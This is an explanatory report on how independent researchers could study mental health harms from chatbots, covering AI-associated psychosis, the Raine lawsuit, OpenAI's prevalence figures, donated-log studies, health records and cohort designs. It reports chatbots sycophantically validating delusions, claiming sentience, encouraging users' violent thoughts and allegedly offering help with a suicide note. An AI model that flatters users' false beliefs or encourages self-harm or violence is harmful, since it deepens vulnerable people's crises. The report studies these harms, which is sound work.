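# Independent researcher access to chatbot conversations for studying mental health harms

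## What are the harms, and why do conversation records matter?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people's messages in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, for anything from homework to companionship. Some users have become delusional, suicidal or heavily dependent on the chatbot during long conversations. Nobody yet knows how often the chatbot caused these problems, how often it worsened an existing illness, and how often it played no part.

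Much of the evidence that could settle this question is in conversation logs held by the chatbot companies. A conversation log is the stored record of a user's exchanges with a chatbot, including both sides' messages and data such as the time and the model version. Independent researchers are those whose questions, analysis and publication the company cannot control. So far, they have worked mainly from logs that users donated and from health records. Studying the companies' logs as well, without exposing the people in those logs, raises problems of research design, privacy law and medical ethics.

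### The reported harms

The most discussed harm is AI-associated psychosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. In these cases it mostly takes the form of delusions, which are false beliefs that a person keeps despite clear evidence against them. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use the label for cases in which new or worsening delusions accompany sustained chatbot use. They stress that it describes a pattern and is not a diagnosis. The label also does not imply that chatbot use caused the delusions. A delusional spiral is the process in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together over many exchanges.

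Mania, a state of abnormally high energy with racing thoughts and little sleep, can accompany the delusions. Another harm is suicidal crisis, in which a person discusses or plans suicide with the chatbot. Emotional dependence is harder to define, since many people enjoy talking to a chatbot without harm. OpenAI counts a user as dependent when they show signs of an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

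Research on these harms is new. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases and found 119 eligible articles. Only seven dealt specifically with AI psychosis, a topic the review describes as heavily conceptual and hypothetical. The review also warns that press reports and lawsuits cannot show how common the harms are or what caused them.

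Many users say that chatbots help them. In the surveys that Diel and colleagues cite, between 24% and 48.7% of users turned to chatbots for their mental health, and the first systematic reviews found them promising as clinical tools. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that about one in five young people seek mental health advice from chatbots, up from one in eight a year earlier. But the evidence of benefit and the reports of severe harm come largely from different settings. The clinical studies typically tested chatbots under professional oversight or with special safeguards, while the worst reports concern general-purpose chatbots that people used alone, so neither body of evidence refutes the other.

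### The case of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian schoolboy, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, which no court has yet tested, they say Adam began to use ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and history. By late autumn, they say, he was writing to it about being lonely and feeling nothing, and later about suicide. They allege that its replies validated his darkest thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and, near the end, offered to help with a suicide note.

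The complaint is also unusually detailed about what a company may know about one user. The Raines allege that OpenAI's automated moderation system, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April. By March, their son was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. But they allege that the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. His parents learned of the conversations only because they searched his devices after his death.

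OpenAI denies responsibility and cites the same log as evidence. In a court filing reported by Claims Journal (2025), the company's lawyers argued that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. They said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had written about having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accused the family of quoting "selective portions" of the chats.

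Both sets of counts could be accurate. The Raines report that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. That total may include both replies that encouraged him and replies that urged him to call a helpline, and only someone who reads the messages in order can separate the two. Even then, that reader could not tell from one log what would have happened to Adam without the chatbot.

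The Raines allege that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's instructions on suicide and self-harm on 12 February 2025, and that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. Other changes in Adam's life during those months could also explain the increase. Comparing many users' records from before and after 12 February would be a much better test, and OpenAI holds those records.

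The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the case among the ChatGPT product liability cases. This coordinated group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### How a chatbot produces its replies

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text. The model takes the conversation so far as input and builds its reply piece by piece, predicting a likely continuation. Prediction by itself does not include checking facts, so a fluent and confident answer can be wrong. Earlier messages also shape the reply because they are part of the input. If a user has spent two hours describing a secret discovery, more talk of the discovery is a likely continuation.

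Developers then adjust the model, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate sample answers and further training makes the preferred kind more frequent. People tend to like agreement, and one recognised result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to mirror or validate what the user has said even when it is inaccurate or harmful. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which leading models validated users 50% more than other humans did. In a passage that the Raines quote, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

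Many chatbots also have a memory feature that saves details from one conversation and feeds them into later ones, so a reply may depend on something the user wrote weeks before. The Raines say that this feature was on by default in ChatGPT and that Adam left it on. A researcher who has only one transcript may therefore be unable to tell why the chatbot replied as it did.

Olisaeloka and colleagues combine these parts into a provisional mechanism. A person starts with an ordinary task, comes to trust the chatbot and begins to share personal matters or odd ideas. The chatbot validates them, rarely objecting as a friend might, and the person's growing conviction shapes its next replies. They also consider it equally plausible that the illness comes first and drives the heavy use, which then makes the illness worse. A log that begins only after the conversation has turned strange is of little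 use for distinguishing these explanations. In an interview for *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Rodrigo, 2026), the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei describes a "relational drift" from practical use into personal advice. If she is right, the earlier months of practical use, such as homework questions, are also evidence.

### What a log contains and what it lacks

A full log contains every message from both sides in order, the time of each, and any files or images the user uploaded. A researcher can use it to work out who first raised an idea, how the chatbot responded, how long the sessions lasted and whether they ran through the night. The company may also hold the details saved in memory, the moderation scores, the settings and the model version. The model version matters because OpenAI has begun to re-route sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considers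 safer, so a single conversation can include responses from different models.

The gaps in conversation logs are just as important. A log contains no diagnosis, and it records sleep, medication, drug use, a bereavement or a lost job only if the user mentions them. Even then, researchers have only the user's account. Each log covers one company's product, so researchers lose track of anyone who moves to another chatbot. It also doesn't show what happened afterwards. A user who stops writing may have recovered, been admitted to hospital, died or cancelled their subscription.

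A case that Olisaeloka and colleagues describe shows how misleading a chat log alone could be. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychotic illness came to believe, during prolonged chatbot use, that she could communicate with her dead brother. In the log, the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her that she was not crazy. Her clinicians also knew that she had been going without sleep and taking prescription stimulants, either of which might have contributed to the episode. A researcher with only the transcript might well have attributed the episode entirely to the chatbot.

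### How many people?

The most cited figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which estimated the share of weekly users who showed possible signs of trouble. OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, as Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics noted. The technology news site The Decoder multiplied the two to estimate how many people this represented.

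| What OpenAI estimated | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 0.05% (a wider category, which includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
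| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. OpenAI also warned that the figures might "change materially" as its methods and users changed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new rates. Applying the old 0.07% rate to 900 million users would give 630,000 people, but OpenAI had changed the model and its safeguards in the meantime, so that estimate may mean little.

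How solid is the 560,000? OpenAI itself explained the main difficulty. When a condition is rare, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones, and the company accepted some false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. Suppose that 0.07% is simply the share of users whom the system flagged. Let *r* be the share of truly affected users whom it catches, and *f* the share of unaffected users whom it flags by mistake. The true share *p* then follows from

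0.0007 = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

OpenAI's post did not include the system's error rates, so the rates here are invented for illustration. If the system catches half of the real cases and wrongly flags one unaffected user in 10,000, the true number is about 960,000 people. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags five in 10,000, the true number is about 180,000. These estimates differ by a factor of five, even though the system is right about more than 99.9% of unaffected users in both cases.

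Outsiders also cannot check the definitions against actual conversations. OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, but they were judging whether the model's replies were desirable, not whether users were psychotic. The weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people recur each week or new ones appear, which could change the number of people affected over a year many times over. OpenAI gave no comparison figure either. Some of any 800 million people will be psychotic or manic in a given week whether or not they use a chatbot, so 0.07% is not an estimate of how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Diel and colleagues note that nobody independent has verified OpenAI's figures. The figures are still useful because even the lowest of these readings would mean a great many people.

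### Access and privacy

OpenAI's percentages are the kind of data that aggregate access provides. Researchers receive counts or summaries and never see individual conversations. This protects users well and can reveal large trends, but it limits researchers to the categories the company chose. With record-level access, researchers can analyse individual conversations, usually under strict controls. This lets them apply a different definition, look for the system's mistakes, or trace whether the user or the chatbot introduced a belief.

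The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the Raine family's lawyers, argues that researchers need at least transcripts, and preferably records that follow one anonymised user across many sessions and link to information about that person's health and circumstances. The research case for these fuller records is hard to dispute, because a single transcript leaves out so much. But each addition makes the person easier to identify, and the conversations are already unusually intimate, partly because people do not fear a chatbot's judgement. Users also write about relatives and friends, who never agreed to be included in the data.

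The long, candid chat logs that could best show how a crisis developed are also among the most private things people write. This conflict has already come up in court over the Raine transcripts. OpenAI submitted them under seal, citing their sensitivity, though as the defendant it also had an interest in what the public would read. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what should become public. Researchers who want thousands of such logs face the same conflict on a larger scale.

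## What have researchers learned without company records?

Researchers without access to the companies' logs have looked for mental health harms in logs that users donated, reports from users and their families, hospital records, news stories, public collections of chats, and conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Each source leaves out some people, and most cover only part of a person's chatbot use.

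### Donated logs

The closest look at delusional spirals so far is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations in the logs of 19 people. The Stanford-led team recruited people through an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Journalists referred some participants, and other logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. The team then dropped any logs that were not in English, were hard to parse or contained no sign of delusion.

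Because of that last step, every log in the sample contains delusional talk. The study can describe what happens during a spiral, but it can't show how often spirals happen or how these conversations differ from those of heavy users who stay well. Most of the chats were also with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has admitted was too agreeable.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for the content of individual messages, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. The 391,562 messages were too many to code by hand, so the team had a language model score each one from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted a code, and counted scores above a cutoff as matches.

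To check the model's work, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves without seeing its answers. The model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so they also calculated kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.566 between the model and the human majority and 0.613 among the humans, so the model did about as well as could be expected on a task where people often disagree. But it did badly on some questions, such as whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities, where kappa was only 0.08.

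For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Nearly four in ten of the violence flags were wrong, even with a strict cutoff. This is a good reason to be cautious about any company's automated counts. The researchers reviewed only flagged messages, so they could not find cases the model had missed.

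Moore and colleagues then looked at how the chatbots responded to the confirmed messages:

| What the user expressed | Chatbot discouraged it | Chatbot encouraged or facilitated it |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal or self-harm thoughts (69 messages) | 56.4% | 9.9% |
| Violent thoughts about others (82 messages) | 16.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's introduction and chart both give the rate of encouraging violence as a third. One passage gives it as 17%, which is probably the rate for discouraging violence, repeated by mistake. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards.

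These percentages come from very few messages. The 9.9% is about seven messages, and a few participants may account for many of them. They show that such replies happened in real crises, which is important for safety, but they are a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general reply this way.

The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

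### Does the chatbot lead or follow?

A chatbot that endorses a delusion might be strengthening it, or it might only be echoing a user who would have become just as deluded anyway. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities using logs from 19 people recruited through the same channels. They classified each of 390,447 messages by whether it endorsed a delusion, and found that 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' did.

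Their statistical model predicts each message from the delusional messages before it. With *H* for the human and *C* for the chatbot, it can be written as

log-odds(user's message is delusional) = *α*<sub>H</sub> + *β*<sub>CH</sub>*z*<sub>CH</sub> + *β*<sub>HH</sub>*z*<sub>HH</sub>

log-odds(chatbot's message is delusional) = *α*<sub>C</sub> + *β*<sub>HC</sub>*z*<sub>HC</sub> + *β*<sub>CC</sub>*z*<sub>CC</sub>

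The log-odds of an event with probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and each *α* is a baseline. Each *z* is a running total of influence along one path, such as from chatbot to human (*CH*). It jumps with every delusional message from the source and then fades at a rate *λ* per turn, so that half of the influence is gone after (ln 2)/*λ* turns. Each *β* measures how strongly that total affects the next message. Fitting the model to the logs gave these estimates:

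| Path of influence | Initial strength (*β*) | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated influence, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user has a large effect on the chatbot, but the effect fades within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user starts out much weaker but lasts longer. On average, the chatbot's effect on its own later replies is by far the largest, probably because its earlier replies are part of its input. For example, a chatbot that has called a user's theory revolutionary will tend to keep calling it that.

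To test the echo explanation, Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user and refitted the model. The new model fit much worse, with a test statistic of 2,988, when anything above about 8 would have been statistically significant. In these logs, then, knowing what the chatbot has said helps predict what the user will say next, even after accounting for what the user has already said.

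But prediction doesn't establish causation. If a user has gone three nights without sleep, both sides of the conversation may grow stranger, and the change may simply appear first in the chatbot's messages. The team acknowledges this problem and notes that it would be unethical to test for causation by deliberately exposing people to a chatbot that feeds their delusions. The labels are also a weakness, because the program that labelled each message also saw the three messages before it. A delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the user's next message look delusional too, and that error would appear in the model as influence. The results count against the idea that chatbots only echo their users, but they don't settle how much harm the chatbots did.

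### Who comes forward

The Human Line Project has been important to this research for more than its donated logs. It began with a handful of people chatting on Reddit, including Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Canada. Michigan Public (2026) put its membership at around 200 in January 2026, including friends and relatives of affected people. The Hustle's undated article *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* puts it at about 400. The group began vetting new members after defenders of AI trolled its early meetings. Vetting is sensible for a support group, but it limits researchers who recruit there to people whom the group has accepted and who see the chatbot as a cause of their trouble.

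The group also collected written reports through a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed the reports sent between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 185 reports, 95 from affected people and 90 from others, mostly relatives and partners. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third rater settled disagreements.

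The raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports (55.1%). In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of all reports, relationship breakdown in 33.0% and job loss in 16.8%. Four reports described a death by suicide. The short written accounts often gave even clinicians too little information to judge whether delusions were present, and their kappa on that question was only 0.52.

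Some of the figures depend heavily on which questions were on the form. Previous psychiatric diagnoses appear in 54.7% of the first-hand reports but only 8.9% of the second-hand ones. The form for relatives and friends had no question about previous diagnoses, so the difference is probably mostly due to the form, and the combined figure of 32.4% is likely too low. The same form did have a direct question about whether the person had become isolated. Second-hand reports are still valuable because people in the middle of a delusion often cannot recognise it. Loss of insight was 37.9 percentage points more common in the second-hand reports.

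Among the 86 reports that gave a date, most placed the start of the harms in the second or third quarter of 2025. The timing may be related to two changes to ChatGPT that Morrin and colleagues point out. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained memory across chats the same month. But the cluster can't be attributed to either change, because chatbot use was also growing, and the form opened that August and people tend to report recent events.

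News coverage is an even more selective source of cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) analyzes 71 articles, found through Google News, about 36 separate cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, or 57.4%. The abstract describes these as cases, but they are articles, so the percentage measures what gets published, and a death that ten newspapers covered would count ten times.

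Lawsuits probably explain some of this. Of the 45 articles coded for mentions of legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of 61 articles, and police or medical documents in just one. Only four of the 71 articles explicitly raised another possible explanation for what happened. Press reports brought the problem to public attention long before formal monitoring existed, and they remain a good way to learn of new kinds of harm. But reporters usually see only the excerpts that a family or its lawyers choose to release.

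The logs, the self-reports and the press cases overlap too much to count as three independent confirmations of the same pattern. The Human Line Project supplied logs to the Stanford team and reports to Morrin's team at King's College London, and some of the log donors had already appeared in prominent news stories. All 19 log donors talked about the chatbot as if it were sentient, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme in the delusional self-reports, but some of the same people may be behind both findings.

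Some researchers who worked without company records still received support from AI companies. Moore and colleagues received computing credits from OpenAI and Google and a gift from OpenAI. Two members of Morrin's team have OpenAI funding for unrelated research, but the team says OpenAI had no part in its study.

### Counting cases in health records

Unlike a support group or a newspaper, a hospital can count the patients its cases come from. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched clinical notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for AI-related words. The notes ran from December 2022 to April 2026 and covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care. The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the remaining notes by hand.

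That left 73 patients. For 28 of them, the notes described chatbot use that had made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes.

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. That is plausible, but clinicians may also ask more about recent habits when a psychosis is new, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients, and that it seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. This looks quite different from many press stories, but the judgement depends on what busy clinicians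 happened to write down.

In Denmark, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". It found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. The most common harm involved delusions, in 11 patients, and others involved suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The group also found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company when they were lonely.

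Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the search could find only those whose use came up and was recorded in the notes. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks part of the increase over time came from staff becoming more aware of the technology. Both views are reasonable, so neither the total nor the trend can be assumed accurate.

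### Can 0.013% be compared with 0.07%?

Vanderbilt's 28 cases amount to 0.013% of its 215,712 patients. Bergson and colleagues are wrong to say that this figure "converges with" OpenAI's estimates, including the one that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The two figures differ in the people, periods and cases they cover. OpenAI's figure covers everyone active on ChatGPT in a given week, most of whom are presumably not psychiatric patients. Vanderbilt's covers people in mental health care over more than three years, some of whom may never have used a chatbot. OpenAI counted possible signs in messages, whether or not the chatbot had anything to do with them. Vanderbilt counted only patients who had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder and a clinician's note linking chatbot use to worse symptoms.

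The rate among the psychiatric patients is about five times lower than the other figure. If both figures measured the same thing, it should be much higher, especially over three years. The most likely reasons for the difference are that the Vanderbilt definition is far narrower and that many cases never appeared in the notes.

The paper also wrongly describes the 0.013% as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis. The 215,712 patients it was divided by include everyone who received mental health care. Dividing by psychosis patients alone would give a higher rate. If, hypothetically, 5% of the patients had such a diagnosis, the rate would be 0.26%, twenty times higher.

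The Danish study found 38 patients out of nearly 54,000, or 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's figure. The match is not confirmation, because delusions were the main problem for only 11 of the 38. For others it was an eating disorder or obsessive thoughts. The health records establish that clinicians are seeing such patients, and 28 and 38 are best treated as minimum counts of the cases that reached the notes.

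### Public chats and simulated users

Large collections of chatbot conversations are already public. The best known is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to ChatGPT through a website and recorded the conversations of people who agreed. Another, LMSYS-Chat-1M, came from a website where visitors could try and compare different models. These collections are very useful for research on everyday requests.

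Public collections such as WildChat are much less useful for studying delusional spirals. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night has little reason to do it on a public research site that records everything, and someone who visits once to try a free model leaves no months-long history. The first million WildChat conversations also date from 2023 and 2024, before most of the harms in the 185 reports began. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford team's second log study, argues that tests need long conversations by vulnerable people, which general collections do not capture.

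Researchers can avoid the privacy problem, and avoid putting real people at risk, by simulating users. A researcher writes a script, or has a second language model play a person who is becoming delusional, and records how the chatbot responds. The researcher can run the same script on a dozen models and change one thing at a time, such as how early the delusion appears. In one such test that Moore and colleagues describe, every model reinforced delusions to some extent.

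Researchers who simulate a user have to decide, in the script or in the instructions to the second model, whether the user grows more convinced when the chatbot agrees and whether they back down when it objects. Those are the reactions the researchers want to learn about. Mehta and colleagues also criticize many of these tests for relying on unstated theories of how users behave. Researchers can therefore use a simulation to establish that a chatbot will endorse a delusion under certain conditions, but not how the endorsement affects a real person. Tests that reach a model through a programming interface may also miss features of the consumer app, such as memory.

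*DelusionEval* combines simulation with real logs. The team took 589 passages, most about 20 messages long, from 18 of the donated logs and had other models answer the users' messages. The original chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, 86.2% of the time. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, did so 15.6% of the time.

That comparison exaggerates the improvement. When the team ran GPT-4o again on the same passages, its rate was 50.3%, although GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. The researchers had picked the passages because the original replies were harmful, so new replies were bound to look better. The fair comparison is between 50.3% and 15.6%, still a large drop.

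The most worrying result is that chatbots responded worse to suicidal thoughts in longer conversations. They failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the short passages and 41.1% of the time when the team included 350 earlier messages. A safety test that uses only short conversations could therefore miss much of the problem. Moore and colleagues did not release the longer versions because they could not reliably remove identifying details from them.

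When researchers replay logs through a new model, the user's next message is still the one sent to the old model, whatever the new model answers. If GPT-5.4 gently challenges a belief, researchers can't tell whether the user would have listened, argued or switched to another chatbot.

### How the sources compare

None of these sources combines a known population with each person's full history of chatbot use. The health records come closest to covering a known population, and the donated logs come closest to providing full histories.

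| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Donated logs | How a spiral develops message by message, and how the chatbot responds | How common spirals are, or how these users differ from heavy users who stay well |
| Self-reports | What harms people and their families describe, including effects outside the chat | Whether the account is accurate or complete, or how common the harm is |
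| Health records | Diagnoses, and a minimum number of cases among a known group of patients | Cases that nobody wrote down, people who never sought care, or what the chatbot said |
| Press cases | New and severe kinds of harm, often early | Typical outcomes, or what was left out of the published excerpts |
| Public chat collections | Everyday use by large numbers of people | Long, private conversations, or what happened to the user |
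| Simulated users and replayed logs | How different models respond to the same messages | How a real person would react to the new reply |

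## Which records and study designs would answer the open questions?

Four questions remain open. How common are the harms? Do chatbots cause them, or attract people who are already becoming unwell? Who is most vulnerable? And which product features, such as memory or an overly agreeable model, make harm more likely?

Whether chatbots cause these harms is the hardest question to answer. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* warns that people with emerging psychosis or loneliness may be the ones who seek out chatbots. Researchers therefore need records that show whether the symptoms or loneliness began before the chatbot use, and they need them for people who stayed well, because logs from people who came to harm can't resolve this alone.

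### Why single replies are not enough

Most safety tests score a chatbot's individual replies, often just the last one in a short scripted conversation. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue that this misses much of the danger. They think risk usually builds over days or weeks, as the chatbot validates a belief, the user becomes more certain of it, and the conversations replace other activities. A person can get worse, for instance by sleeping less and withdrawing from friends, without the chatbot writing anything plainly unsafe. Multi-turn tests tend to stop after five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges.

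In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people who also filled in a depression questionnaire. People with moderate or worse symptoms sought support about twice as often as the others (11.3% of the conversations checked, against 5.3%), but ChatGPT suggested professional help to both groups at almost the same rate (16.9% and 16.0%). Each conversation might look ordinary on its own, and the repeated requests for support only become visible across a person's history.

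The chatbot's behaviour can also change over time. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed four weeks of repeated conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When users described inner distress, the probability that the model asked a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week, although the mix of users' emotional states had not detectably changed. A reply without a follow-up question is not unsafe, so a test of single replies would probably pass each one.

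The timing of advice also matters. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the donated histories of 22 people and put each simulated user through a crisis. Afterwards, 7.4% of the assistant's advice came too early, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same conversations. The advice was often sensible in itself but wrong for the person at that time, such as long-term plans for someone still in acute distress.

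It is less clear how much conversation length adds to the risk. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, found that extending their simulated conversations raised the average score for concerning behaviour by only 5.4%. Those conversations originally had at most ten turns, so the result may be weak evidence about months of use. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues accept that checks on single replies remain essential for acute dangers, such as instructions for suicide. The argument that risk builds gradually is plausible but unproven, and testing it requires records that follow individuals for months.

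### The minimum record

The open questions determine which fields a useful record must have. In the table, "pseudonymous user" means a person whose name has been replaced by a random code, which is the same in all of their conversations.

| Field | What it should contain | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| One pseudonymous user across sessions | Both sides of all the person's conversations over many months | Cause: researchers can't see whether the heavy use or the strange belief came first |
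| Times | The time of every message, in the user's local time | Cause: researchers can't place night-time use or long sessions before or after a crisis |
| Model version | The exact version behind each reply, not just the product name | Features: researchers can't tell whether an update changed the replies |
| System instructions | The hidden text that the company gives the model before the user writes | Features: researchers may blame the model or the user for a change in the instructions |
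| Memory state | Whether memory was on, and which saved details the model received | Features: researchers can't test whether memory makes harm more likely |
| Safety interventions | Helpline messages, break reminders, refusals and switches to another model, with times | Features: researchers can't tell whether the safeguards help |
| A sampling frame that includes unharmed users | The full group from which the company drew the sample, and each person's chance of selection | Frequency and vulnerability: researchers have no total to divide by and nobody to compare the cases with |

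A product name such as "GPT-4o" does not identify the model version precisely enough. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, all under the same name. It also changed ChatGPT's system instructions to make the model less sycophantic, without replacing the model. Researchers could not explain the resulting improvement from a log that recorded only the model version.

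The same document reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Outside researchers could test for this effect only if they knew what the model had received from memory for each reply.

Safety interventions are hard to study because the company aims them at people who seem distressed. Users who receive a helpline message will look worse off than users who don't, even if the message helps. Researchers would need the score that triggers the message and the time it was sent. They could then compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it, who should be similar.

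Company data covers only people who use chatbots. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) compare research on such data to studying the effects of smoking using only records of cigarette buyers. A representative sample of all users, including unharmed ones, would let researchers compare light and heavy users, but it would still leave out people who never use chatbots. To learn whether psychosis is more common among users than non-users, researchers would need a general population survey. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

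To find out who is vulnerable, researchers also need a survey or a health record for details missing from the log, such as age and psychiatric history.

### What is the effect of a conversation?

Researchers have to decide which effect they want to measure before they choose a design. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes several effects, including those of one message, of the policy that governs how the conversation unfolds, and of the whole exchange as it happened, and each requires different assumptions.

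A whole conversation is hard to study because the user wrote half of it. Someone who is already deluded will draw stranger replies from the chatbot, so a bad conversation may result from the illness. A chatbot's policy is easier to study because the company sets it and can change it for many users at once. It is also the part that a company or regulator can act on.

### Following a cohort

In a cohort study, researchers would follow a group of chatbot users over time, recruiting them regardless of their mental health. They would first survey the users' symptoms, sleep, drug use and psychiatric history, then collect each person's chatbot logs and repeat the survey, perhaps monthly. They would compare people who started out similar but later used chatbots differently, and check whether the chatbot use or the symptoms changed first.

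Parikh and colleagues sketch a 12-month study of this kind in 13- to 17-year-olds with no diagnosis of depression. It would measure their chatbot use through both self-reports and app logs, and count new depressive episodes. The analysis would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships, all of which could affect both chatbot use and depression. Parikh and colleagues also note that the chatbot would change during the year, so "daily use" could mean something different in November than in March.

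A smaller cohort already exists. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Users who kept up intense social use had slightly lower well-being, mostly because they also spent less time with other people in person. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so loneliness could have led to the chatbot use instead of the other way round. Logs and more frequent surveys would help establish which came first.

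Drop-out is the main threat to a cohort study. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of their participants, and people in crisis may be especially likely to stop answering. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users get worse, and only 40% of them answer the final survey, compared with 80% of the other users. The researchers would hear from 40 users who got worse and 720 who didn't, and would conclude that 5.3% got worse instead of 10%. If participants had agreed to share their logs throughout, researchers could at least see how those who stopped answering had been using the chatbot.

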